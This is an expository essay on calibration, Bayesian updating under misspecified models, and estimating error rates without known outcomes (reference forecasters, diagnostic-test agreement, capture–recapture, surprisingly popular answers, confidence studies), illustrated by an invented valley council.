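He has done the arithmetic correctly and is almost certain of a false hypothesis. The odds compare his two hypotheses only with each other. Kruschke (2013) points out in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that such a calculation identifies the least bad of the available values but does not show whether that value fits the data.

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth misspecified. With enough data, Bayes' rule then generally favours whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, where closeness means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a coin that lands heads with frequency q and a hypothesis that gives heads probability h, the divergence is

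q ln(q/h) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − h)]

With q = 0.7, this is about 0.184 for the 40 percent hypothesis and 0.583 for the 20 percent one. The difference, about 0.399, is the rate at which the natural logarithm of the odds grows per toss. Over 50 tosses the logarithm grows by about 19.9, which again gives odds of 459 million to one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses.

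Two hypotheses may also be equally close to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the probabilities then need not settle down. Suppose someone assumes that a fair coin has either a 30 percent or a 70 percent chance of landing heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 70 percent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten either way is ordinary, and it makes the odds about 4,800 to one. The lead will keep switching between heads and tails, and he will keep switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

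The man who was certain that the chance was 40 percent can at least discover his mistake with the simplest calibration test, because he keeps forecasting 40 percent and the event happens 70 percent of the time. To correct the mistake, he needs a hypothesis that he gave zero probability at the start, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability above zero once it is there.

### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

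Both men failed because they had ruled out the truth. Ruling out less would not have guaranteed success, because no coherent forecaster is calibrated whatever happens. Dawid had thought in 1982 that such a forecaster was doubtful, but not impossible, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is none. In his proof, the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, the chance is 80 percent when the forecast is 30 percent, and 20 percent when the forecast is 80 percent.

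Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simpler version of the argument, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. In this version, it snows whenever the forecast probability of snow is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. No forecasting method, Bayesian or not, can be calibrated under this rule. The rule produces exactly the alternating sequence when applied to the forecaster who assumed independent tosses, since his forecasts of one half always preceded a 0 and his lower forecasts always preceded a 1.

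Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, though a smuggler who learns where the guards expect him may well go elsewhere. For weather, the result matters only if the sequences that defeat a forecaster are not negligibly rare. Replying to an earlier version of this worry, Dawid argued that some of them must be rare, because any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat every computable method. Belot answered that, by another standard, the sequences on which a forecaster succeeds are rare.

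His standard comes from topology, and a game can illustrate it. Two players build an infinite sequence of weather by taking turns to add as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent this. On each turn, the spoiler adds a snowy day whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50 percent and a dry day otherwise. She continues until the forecasts are wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average, either on the low-forecast days or on the high-forecast days. Her opponent can bring the average error back down, but she raises it again on her next turn, so it never settles at zero. When the spoiler can always win, mathematicians call the set of sequences her opponent is aiming for "meagre" and treat sequences outside it as typical.

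### Whether Bayesians are immodest

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) used such results to argue against the view that rational people must be Bayesians. Suppose someone watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. She is open-minded in the sense that, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would make her think the sequence is probably periodic, and another would make her think it probably isn't.

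It is easy to construct a sequence of digits that keeps an open-minded Bayesian from ever settling on whether it is periodic. The sequence repeats 01 until she thinks it is probably periodic, and then continues with disordered digits until she changes her mind. Next, it repeats everything she has seen so far until she changes her mind back, and it continues like this forever. Belot proves that such sequences are typical in the topological sense, yet she must assign probability one to eventually settling on the right answer. He objects that a theory of rationality should not require people to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

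Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that topology is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. If one player in the same game tries to make the proportion of heads approach one half, the spoiler can add enough heads on each of her turns to push it above 90 percent. The sequences in which the proportion approaches one half are therefore negligible by the topological standard, and anyone who thinks a coin is fair would count as immodest, because a fair coin produces one of those sequences with probability one.

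A stricter version of the standard would require people to assign probability zero to every meagre set. Cisewski and colleagues show that these people would have to be certain that the proportion of heads will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent forever, and that their certainty would survive any evidence. Belot stated neither standard explicitly, so he could try to defend his charge with a narrower one. But the reply shows that "typical" in topology need not mean "likely" or even "plausible".

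Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the charge against people who assign a single exact probability to everything. He would let a person's opinion consist of a set of probability functions, each of which she updates by Bayes' rule. She succeeds only if, from some point on, all the functions in her set favour the right answer. Weatherson constructs a set in which every function assigns a probability of 1 to its own success but a probability of at least 0.5 to the set's failure. He compares the set to a parliament, whose members may reasonably think that they should make laws together, although none of them should think that he should make laws alone.

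Weatherson admits that nobody could reasonably hold the opinions in his example. It is meant only to prove that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. He is more worried that the modesty is fragile, because once the person thinks the sequence is probably periodic, she becomes certain that she will succeed.

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) allows Bayesians to be humble by dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. In Cisewski and colleagues' reconstruction of his example, a coin will change its behaviour at some unknown toss. An observer is certain that the change will come but gives zero probability to its coming at any particular toss, so at every stage she is certain that it is still ahead. Cisewski and colleagues object that she can never learn otherwise.

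This debate is about the infinite long run. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of Belot's worry disappears if one considers an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Any reviewer will have only finitely many observations. But even if Belot's charge fails, the reviewer has reason to distrust a forecaster's certainty of success, since the man who was sure that it rains on odd-numbered days was just as certain that he would succeed.

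Cisewski and colleagues propose a test of modesty that she can partly apply. They ask how many people with rival opinions would come to agree if they shared their evidence. Agreement is likely when the rivals start by giving zero probability to the same things, even if one of those things is true. Suppose two people are both certain that the 70 percent coin lands heads either 20 or 40 percent of the time. One thinks the two equally likely, and the other gives odds of 99 to one in favour of 20 percent. After the same 50 tosses, the first gives odds of 459 million to one in favour of 40 percent and the second gives 4.6 million to one, so they agree almost completely on a wrong answer. The test works better if the group includes someone who allowed for 70 percent at the start, because that person's forecasts will move away from the others', but the council had no such member.

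### Looking for misfit

Someone can test a set of assumptions by checking whether the data look like what those assumptions would produce. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend this as a routine part of Bayesian work. They hold that every model now in use in social science is false, so calculating which model is most probably true misses the point. Adding "none of the above" to the list of models does not easily fix this, because applying Bayes' rule would then require the probability of the data if none of the listed models is true.

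Their procedure is called a posterior predictive check. A statistician fits a model to the data, uses it to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. The man who is sure of 40 percent would simulate sets of 50 tosses with that bias. Only about one set in 60,000 would contain 35 heads or more, as his real data did. This gives him good reason to reject his assumptions even if he has nothing to replace them with. Gelman and Shalizi note that physicists around 1900 likewise knew that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

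The check finds an error only if the error affects the feature that the statistician compares. Suppose the forecaster who assumed independence has seen 100 alternating results. His simulated sets contain about 50 heads on average, and his real data also contain 50. But if he counts how often heads follows heads, he gets about 25 in the simulations and none in the real data. Gelman and Shalizi therefore recommend asking which errors would undermine a particular conclusion, and then choosing a feature that would reveal them.

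They illustrate this with their own research on income and voting in the United States. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the model's estimates against survey averages showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model also failed when they used it to estimate how different ethnic groups voted in the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

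Testing a model against the data that shaped it is weaker than testing it against new data of a different kind. For example, comparing simulated readings with the surveyor's real ones would not reveal that his rope was ten metres short, but the miner's ladder would.

### What moral reflection can predict

People who reflect on their values make predictions too. They predict the consequences of acting on a principle and what they or others will think of it after living with it.

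Suppose some council members support the exclusion because they expect labourers who could petition to demand wages so high that half the harvest would rot. A neighbouring valley then lets its labourers petition and still brings in its usual harvest. These members have made a factual error and lost their reason for the exclusion.

The harvest has no such effect on a member who simply believes that the labourers' interests do not count. He may have expected the same harvest as a colleague who believes that they do, in which case the result is not evidence for either view. In Belot's example from statistics, someone who hears the results of endless coin tosses can learn which way the coin is biased, but never whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

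A member could treat consequences as evidence about basic values if he assumed a connection between them. He might hold, for example, that unjust arrangements usually end in revolt. Thirty years without a revolt would then count in favour of the exclusion. But the labourers may be quiet because they need the wages. He would also have to defend the assumed connection using other moral judgments about which arrangements are unjust.

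Predictions about what people will endorse come closer to testing a basic value. Suppose each of the nine members gives himself a 90 percent chance of still supporting the exclusion after working and sleeping in the camp for a harvest. All nine go, and only two still support it afterward, so their forecasts of their own reactions were badly wrong.

Whether they were also wrong about the labourers depends on whether the camp improved their judgment. A man who takes a job in a slaughterhouse might expect the killing to go on troubling him, then find a year later that it no longer does. He also mispredicted his own reaction, but few people would conclude from this alone that his earlier scruples were mistaken. Counting the members' change of mind as learning and his as numbness requires a view about which experiences make people better judges, and that view is also part of the starting point.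 The camp matters more directly on the view that a moral claim is correct if people would endorse it after hearing everyone it affects.

If all nine had spent a harvest in the camp and still supported the exclusion, their forecasts would have looked well calibrated. Either sound judgment or a shared bias strong enough to survive one harvest would explain that result. But the members saw no reason to go, so they never found out how they would have reacted.

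## Estimating error when no outcome can be observed

The council's members could have gone to the camp to see how they would react, but on many questions nobody can observe the answer. A doctor may never learn which of her patients were infected, and a proofreader never gets a list of the mistakes she missed. Even so, statisticians have devised ways to estimate error rates by comparing several forecasters, tests, reviewers or voters with each other.

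Comparing readings with one another can't reveal an error they all share. The ten metres missing from the surveyor's rope, for example, cancelled out of every comparison he made. Anyone who estimates error without ground truth therefore has to add an assumption from outside the comparisons, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Correcting a forecaster with a calibrated reference

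In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct one forecaster using another that they assume is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen. In their example, an analyst estimates the chance that an investment will double in value. She says 10 percent on half of the occasions and 70 percent on the other half, an average of 40 percent. A reference forecaster always says 50 percent. If the reference is calibrated, the investment doubles half the time, so we can tell without observing any outcomes that the analyst's forecasts are 10 percentage points too low on average.

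A trader could also make money from the conflict by trading with both of them. He buys tickets from the analyst that pay $1 if the investment doubles. She considers 10 cents a fair price on half of the occasions and 70 cents on the other half, so he pays 40 cents on average. He sells the same tickets to the reference forecaster for 50 cents, gaining an average of 10 cents per ticket however often the investment doubles.

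To correct the analyst, Kong and colleagues consider every pattern of outcomes that would make the reference calibrated. In this example, those are the patterns in which the investment doubles half the time overall. They then move the analyst's forecasts as little as possible to fit one of these patterns, changing them from 10 and 70 percent to 20 and 80 percent.

This correction is certain to help if the reference is calibrated. Let a be the frequency with which the investment doubles when the analyst says 10 percent, and b the frequency when she says 70 percent. If the penalty for a forecast is again its squared distance from the result (1 or 0), the correction reduces her average penalty by

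½ [(0.2a − 0.03) + (0.2b − 0.15)] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09

A calibrated reference means that a + b = 1, so the reduction is 0.01 whatever a and b are.

| How often the investment doubles when she says 10% / 70% | Her average penalty | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the analyst has the two kinds of occasion the wrong way round. The correction still improves her forecasts, but they remain worse than forecasting 50 percent every time, which has a penalty of 0.25.

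Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. They prove that a correction with guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two are not mutually calibrated. There is no guarantee otherwise, because a pattern that would make both calibrated may be the real one, and then changing any of the analyst's forecasts would make her penalty worse.

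Suppose the analyst says 30 percent instead of 10. Her forecasts of 30 and 70 percent now average 50, like the reference's. Both forecasters would be calibrated if the investment doubled 30 percent of the time when she says 30 and 70 percent of the time when she says 70, so their forecasts are consistent with each other. But if it doubles 80 percent of the time whichever forecast she gives, both are 30 points too low on average, and comparing them will never show it. Even a calibrated reference would not expose every error. If the investment doubles 70 percent of the time when she says 30 and 30 percent of the time when she says 70, the reference is right on average, but she gives the lower forecast when doubling is more likely.

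Trusting a bad reference can also do harm. In the original example, if the investment doubles 40 percent of the time, the analyst's average was correct and adjusting it raises her penalty by 0.01. Kong and colleagues show that a somewhat miscalibrated reference still guarantees an improvement if the conflict between the forecasters is large enough to outweigh the miscalibration.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three language models answering multiple-choice questions. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. The further training often makes the model more accurate but overconfident, so they used each base model as the reference for its later version. The figures below are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on a set of exam questions called MMLU-Redux.

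| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained model | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

The corrected models answered about as many questions correctly as before. A 2025 method by Luo and colleagues rescales the later model's confidence to match the base model's on questions where the two give the same answer. It has no guarantee, but it did better for LLaMA, reducing the gap to 4.5 points.

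The correction used no known answers, but showing that the base models were better calibrated required them. When nobody knows which model to trust, Kong and colleagues suggest checking on a small set of questions with known answers. They also tried a reference that needs no such evidence. It shuffles the answer options and gives each the same probability. This guarantees calibration because the right answer is equally likely to land in any position. This reference reduced the gap much less because it contains no information about the questions.

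### Other calibration without known outcomes

In scientific studies, the outside assumption can come from the definition of a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. When there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose 1,000 studies produce 400 p-values above 0.5, nearly all from studies of effects that don't exist. There should then be about 800 studies of nonexistent effects, and about 8 of them should have p-values below 0.01. If 100 of the 1,000 p-values are below 0.01, about 8 percent of those 100 findings are false alarms.

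Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, use this reasoning to calculate a calibrated probability for each study from the gaps between neighbouring p-values. They applied the method to a large collection of published results in psychology and neuroscience and found that the q-value, a popular measure of the risk of false discovery, can be severely miscalibrated.

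The calculation goes wrong if the p-values are not evenly spread when there is no effect. Suppose the researchers behind those 800 studies each ran two independent analyses and reported the smaller p-value. Only about 200 of the 800 would then be above 0.5. Someone using the method would infer 400 studies of nonexistent effects and expect 4 false alarms below 0.01, when there would be about 16.

*Align Before You Combine* (2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean putting scores from different sources on a common scale. For example, one program might score a house from its description and another from its measurements. The method runs each program on invented examples ranging from worst to best, then uses the average and spread of those scores to rescale the program's later scores. On data about houses, breast cancer and wine, this worked better than averaging the raw scores.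 But someone has to decide beforehand whether a higher or lower value of each feature is better. If every program gives old houses lower scores but buyers prefer them, rescaling will preserve the mistake.

A sensor's bias can vary with conditions, as when a thermometer reads too high in damp weather. Alamouti and Arjomandi (2025) prove in *Optimal Information Combining for Multi-Agent Systems Using Adaptive Bias Learning* that the possible gain from correcting such biases depends on how much of their variation the conditions predict. Their proof assumes that an algorithm with enough readings will learn how each sensor's bias depends on the conditions. That is doubtful when the sensors share a bias. If every thermometer reads one degree too high on damp days, their readings match those of accurate thermometers in a place where damp days are one degree warmer.

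### Estimating the accuracy of tests from their agreement

Doctors often evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. If they treat the older test as always right, they blame the new test for some of the older one's mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of both tests without knowing who has the disease. The method requires results from two populations with different rates of the disease.

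Their example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Researchers had given both to people in an American school district and in a sanatorium.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

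The six unknowns are the proportion infected in each population and each test's rates of false positives and false negatives. Each row of the table gives three independent proportions, because the fourth follows from the other three, so two populations give six numbers for six unknowns. A single population would give three numbers for five unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of values would fit.

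To connect the unknowns to the results, Hui and Walter assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the two tests err independently. Among infected people, for example, those whom the Mantoux test misses are no more likely than others to be missed by the Tine test. Let θ be the proportion infected, α₁ and α₂ the tests' false positive rates, and β₁ and β₂ their false negative rates. The proportion of people who test positive twice should then be

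θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

The other results have similar formulas, and Hui and Walter solve all of them together. They estimate that 2.7 percent of the school district and 71.7 percent of the sanatorium were infected. They also estimate that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of infections and gave 0.7 percent of uninfected people a false positive. For the Tine test, the figures were 3.1 and 1.6 percent. With these values, the formula predicts that 2.5 percent of the school district, or 14 people, would test positive on both tests, which matches the observed number.

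Hui and Walter could partly check this result because laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. The Mantoux test missed 3.0 percent of them and the Tine test 3.3 percent, close to the estimates. This is encouraging, but the check doesn't cover the false positive rates, and the patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data.

The equations have another solution, in which 97.3 percent of the school district was infected and both tests were wrong almost every time. This solution fits the table equally well, much as the reversed explanation fitted the woman who drinks coffee and refuses heroin. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

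The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the tests in their example both measure a skin reaction. An invented case shows the effect of a shared cause of error. Suppose the valley's doctor has two tests for unsafe wells, and harmless iron in the water affects both. Each test comes out positive for 90 percent of the wells that are unsafe or contain iron, and for 10 percent of all other wells. In the upper valley, 10 percent of wells are unsafe, and in the lower valley, 30 percent are. In both, another 20 percent are safe but contain iron.

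| | Hui and Walter's method | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe wells in the upper valley | 30% | 10% |
| Unsafe wells in the lower valley | 50% | 30% |
| Safe wells that test positive, upper valley | 10% | 28% |
| Safe wells that test positive, lower valley | 10% | 33% |
| Unsafe wells that test negative | 10% | 10% |

The method classifies the iron-rich wells as unsafe because both tests tend to give the same result for them. The estimates fit the test results perfectly, so testing more wells would not reveal the mistake.

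Statisticians have tried to solve this problem with models that allow for shared errors. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that such a model can give biased estimates of accuracy if it makes the wrong assumption about how the errors are related. With only a few tests, models that make different assumptions may fit the results about equally well yet disagree about how accurate the tests are. *Latent Class Analysis*, on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the models are typically very hard to tell apart even with ten tests, more than most studies could use.

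The direction of the bias is sometimes predictable. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, an analyst who assumes independence will overestimate their accuracy, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*. That paper's analysis of genetic tests found no convincing evidence of shared errors. A simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as if it were always correct.

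A statistician can also use knowledge of how the tests work. In *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, Kadane (2026) groups biologically similar tests and assumes independence only between groups. This would help the doctor if she had a third test that she knew iron did not affect. The most effective remedy is to find out the truth in some cases. In a later study, summarised by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that definitive results for even a small percentage of patients made the accuracy estimates insensitive to assumptions about shared errors.

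### Estimating missed errors from the overlap between reviewers

Suppose the valley's clerk and its schoolteacher separately read a draft of the charter for mistakes. The clerk finds 20, the teacher finds 25, and 10 mistakes are on both lists. The teacher has found half of the clerk's mistakes. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 25 are half of all the mistakes in the draft. This gives a total of

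20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together they have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different mistakes, so they have missed 15.

Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them and count how many of the next catch have marks. The simple calculation assumes that the two catches are independent and that every animal is equally easy to catch. If the clerk checks mainly spelling and the teacher mainly arithmetic, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. With only 5 mistakes in common, for example, the estimate would be 100.

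Overlap can also be too high, because both readers notice the same obvious mistakes. On average, each of the three drafts below would produce lists of 20 and 25 mistakes, with 10 in common.

| What the draft contains | Total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mistakes, all equally easy to find | 50 | 15 |
| The same 50, and 40 that neither reader could ever see | 90 | 55 |
| 20 easy mistakes and 80 hard ones | 100 | 65 |

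In the third draft, the clerk has a 60 percent chance of finding each easy mistake and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. The teacher's chances are 75 and 12.5 percent. On average, the clerk finds 12 easy mistakes and 8 hard ones, the teacher finds 15 and 10, and 9 easy mistakes and 1 hard one appear on both lists.

The 40 invisible mistakes in the second draft have no effect on either list. If the clerk and the teacher both grew up believing that the labourers' interests don't count, excluding those interests is one of these mistakes. Neither of them will write it down, so no calculation from their lists can include it.

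More readers would not solve the problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that the size of a population is not identifiable if animals differ in how easy they are to catch, unless the analyst makes assumptions about those differences that the data cannot test. The problem remains even if the estimate covers only the animals that could be observed, which is how some biologists defend the method. In one example with six capture occasions, every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at least once. Two different assumptions about how the chances vary predict exactly the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on up to six times. If the researchers have seen 100 animals, one assumption implies that they missed 22 and the other that they missed 15.

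Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) reply in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the population size is identifiable if the analyst commits in advance to a suitable family of assumptions. For example, she may assume that there are at most two kinds of animal, one easier to catch than the other. Four capture occasions are then enough to identify the population size, provided every animal can be caught.

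Link accepted the mathematics, but answered that the data give no reason to choose one family over another. His example can be adapted to four people reading a draft. Together they find 65 mistakes, of which 28 were found by only one reader, 18 by two, 12 by three and 7 by all four. One explanation is that each reader has a 25 percent chance of finding each of three quarters of the mistakes, and a 75 percent chance of finding each of the rest. The draft then contains about 85 mistakes, and the readers missed 20. Another explanation is that the chances follow a beta distribution, varying continuously from mistake to mistake, with many close to zero. The draft then contains 128 mistakes, and the readers missed 63. Among the mistakes that are found, both explanations predict the same proportions found by one, two, three and four readers.

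In *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2009) argue that formulating the statistical problem differently overcomes Link's difficulty. But no such method can show from the readers' lists whether the draft contains the 40 invisible mistakes, because adding them does not change either reader's chance of producing any particular list.

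### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect

Majority votes are unreliable when most people share a misconception and only a few know better. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. To find the better answer, they choose the one that is more common than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

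One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. The figures here are invented:

| | Share of people | Their probability that Philadelphia is the capital | Share they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
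| Answer no | 40% | 20% | 66% |

On average, people expect about 73 percent to say yes and 27 percent to say no. But 40 percent say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular and replaces "yes", the majority answer.

The predictions in the table follow from an assumption about what people know. Suppose everyone understands that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would if it weren't. Someone who thinks it 60 percent likely to be the capital will then predict 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent. More generally, let s be the share who would say yes if the answer is yes, and t the share who would say yes if it is no. A person who gives "yes" a probability of q predicts

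q × s + (1 − q) × t

If s is larger than t and nobody is completely certain, every prediction of the share voting yes lies between them. The actual share is t when the true answer is no, which is lower than everyone predicted, and s when it is yes, which is higher. Under these assumptions, and with enough voters, the surprisingly popular answer is always correct, even if most people are wrong.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on 490 questions with known answers. They asked about state capitals and general knowledge, had dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and had art professionals and others estimate the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. This is a substantial improvement, but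 a reviewer using the method would still have to expect many mistakes.

The method depends on some people having relevant knowledge. If nobody knows anything about Pennsylvania except that Philadelphia is famous, perhaps 90 percent will say yes whether or not it is the capital. In the formula, s and t are then equal, so people predict that 90 percent will say yes, and 90 percent do. Any small difference between the prediction and the vote is due to chance, so using it to choose an answer is no better than tossing a coin.

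The method can fail when the people who know the right answer misjudge what everyone else believes. Suppose the 40 percent who say no assume that most people know about Harrisburg, so they expect only 20 percent to say yes, while the 60 percent who say yes expect 80 percent to agree with them. The average prediction is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent. Since 60 percent say yes, which is more than predicted, the method selects "yes", the wrong answer.

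A false belief can also be more common than people realise. If 8 percent of the valley secretly believe that a well is cursed, and people expect only 2 percent to say so, the surprisingly popular answer is that the well is cursed. In the council, no answer would be surprisingly popular, because all nine members would say that the labourers' interests do not count and predict that everyone else would agree. In a vote of the whole valley, 3 percent might disagree when people had expected 1 percent, and the method would then favour the view that the labourers' interests count. But nobody could tell from these percentages alone whether the dissenters had learned something by working beside the labourers or were mistaken like the believers in the cursed well.

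### What each method takes from outside the data

| Method | What someone has to assume | An error the data would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a forecaster with a reference | The reference is calibrated, at least approximately | Both forecasters are too low by the same amount |
| Comparing tests in two populations | The tests err independently and equally often in both populations, and the standard test beats chance | Iron makes safe wells test positive on both tests |
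| Comparing reviewers' lists | How the chance of finding a mistake varies between mistakes | Some mistakes are invisible to every reviewer |
| Choosing the surprisingly popular answer | Some people have relevant knowledge, and people understand how the truth would affect the vote | A false belief is more common than people expect |

Some of these assumptions are easier to support than others. A doctor who knows that one test looks for a bacterium and another for damage to the lungs has reason to think their errors are mostly independent. She can also investigate a few cases more thoroughly. A forecaster may have a long record on similar questions whose outcomes eventually became known. The assumption behind the overlap estimate is the hardest to support, because it concerns mistakes that nobody has found.

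On the question of the labourers, the council has no forecaster with a record of being right and no cases it can settle beyond doubt. It could still look for someone whose errors are unlikely to resemble its own. The labourers are an obvious choice because they did not grow up in the valley, although they have an interest in the answer. But the council's rule about petitions prevents it from hearing them.

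## Trying internal checks on questions with known answers

Nobody can count the errors that the council's checks missed, because there is no agreed list of the right answers. But a researcher can try an internal check on questions whose answers she already knows. She collects answers from people or language models, runs the check without the answer key, then uses the key to count the wrong answers that passed.

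Many of these studies sum up a check's performance in one number, called the AUROC. This is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect check scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the check tends to favour wrong answers.

A score describes the check only on questions like those in the experiment, so the choice of questions can decide the result.

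### Confidence follows the popular answer

The simplest internal check is to ask people how sure they are. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each answer, the students rated how likely it was to be right, from 50 to 100 percent. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat had deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people, and on 13 of them a clear majority chose the wrong answer.

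For each student, he measured whether confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Consider all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the student was surer of one than the other. Let C be the number of pairs in which she was surer of the right answer, and D the number in which she was surer of the wrong one. The measure, called gamma, is

(C − D) / (C + D)

A student's gamma is 1 if she was always surer of the right answer and −1 if she was always surer of the wrong one. The last column converts the students' average gamma into a share of pairs.

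| Questions | Number | Average gamma | Pairs in which the right answer had more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 0.47 | 74% |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Most students wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 38% |
| All questions | 105 | 0.24 | 62% |

Across all the questions, confidence looks like a moderately useful guide. But on the misleading ones, higher confidence went with wrong answers. The students got only 23 percent of those questions right, with an average confidence of 69 percent. The better-informed half of the students showed the same pattern as the other half.

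Answering twice did not help either. On the misleading questions, students repeated their wrong answers more often than their right ones. They also gave the same answer both times more often on these questions (84 percent) than on questions with no clear majority answer (80 percent).

Koriat's explanation is that different people draw on much the same considerations when they answer a question. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) includes the question of whether Toronto or Venice is further north. The answer is Venice, but suppose that 70 percent of the considerations likely to come to mind, such as Canada's winters, favour Toronto, and that each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. Then 78 percent will answer "Toronto". All three considerations will agree for 44 percent of those people, but for only about 13 percent of those who answer "Venice". If people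 are surer when their considerations agree, those who are wrong will be surer on average than those who are right.

The later paper compiles 16 experiments, on topics such as memory for sentences and the lengths of lines, and all 16 showed the same reversal. In five of them, other researchers had picked out the misleading items in advance, so the result there did not depend on Koriat sorting the questions by the answers he received.

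Koriat then gave 120 students 62 questions that most people get right and 62 that most get wrong, matched for the size of the majority. The AUROC of confidence was 0.60 on the first set, 0.43 on the second and 0.52 on both together. When he counted the majority's answer as the right one, the combined figure rose to 0.59, so confidence predicted agreement with the majority better than it predicted correctness.

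Misleading questions are uncommon, and Koriat had to search for many of his. When he drew questions at random from a class, such as which of two European countries is larger, people were right almost 80 percent of the time and the AUROC of confidence was 0.67. Confidence is therefore worth taking seriously on everyday subjects. It helps less when a reviewer doesn't know whether her question is misleading, because average confidence in the matched sets was 70 percent on both kinds of question, while accuracy was 31 percent on the misleading ones and 69 percent on the others. If one question in ten were misleading, people with these averages would be right about 65 percent of the time. If half were, they would be equally confident but right 50 percent of the time.

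The explanation requires people to draw on the same considerations. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* predicts that people with similar experiences will do so, but suggests this may not hold for questions about personality. The council's members had all grown up in one valley, so their confidence about the labourers could easily have come from shared considerations.

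### Errors that a language model repeats

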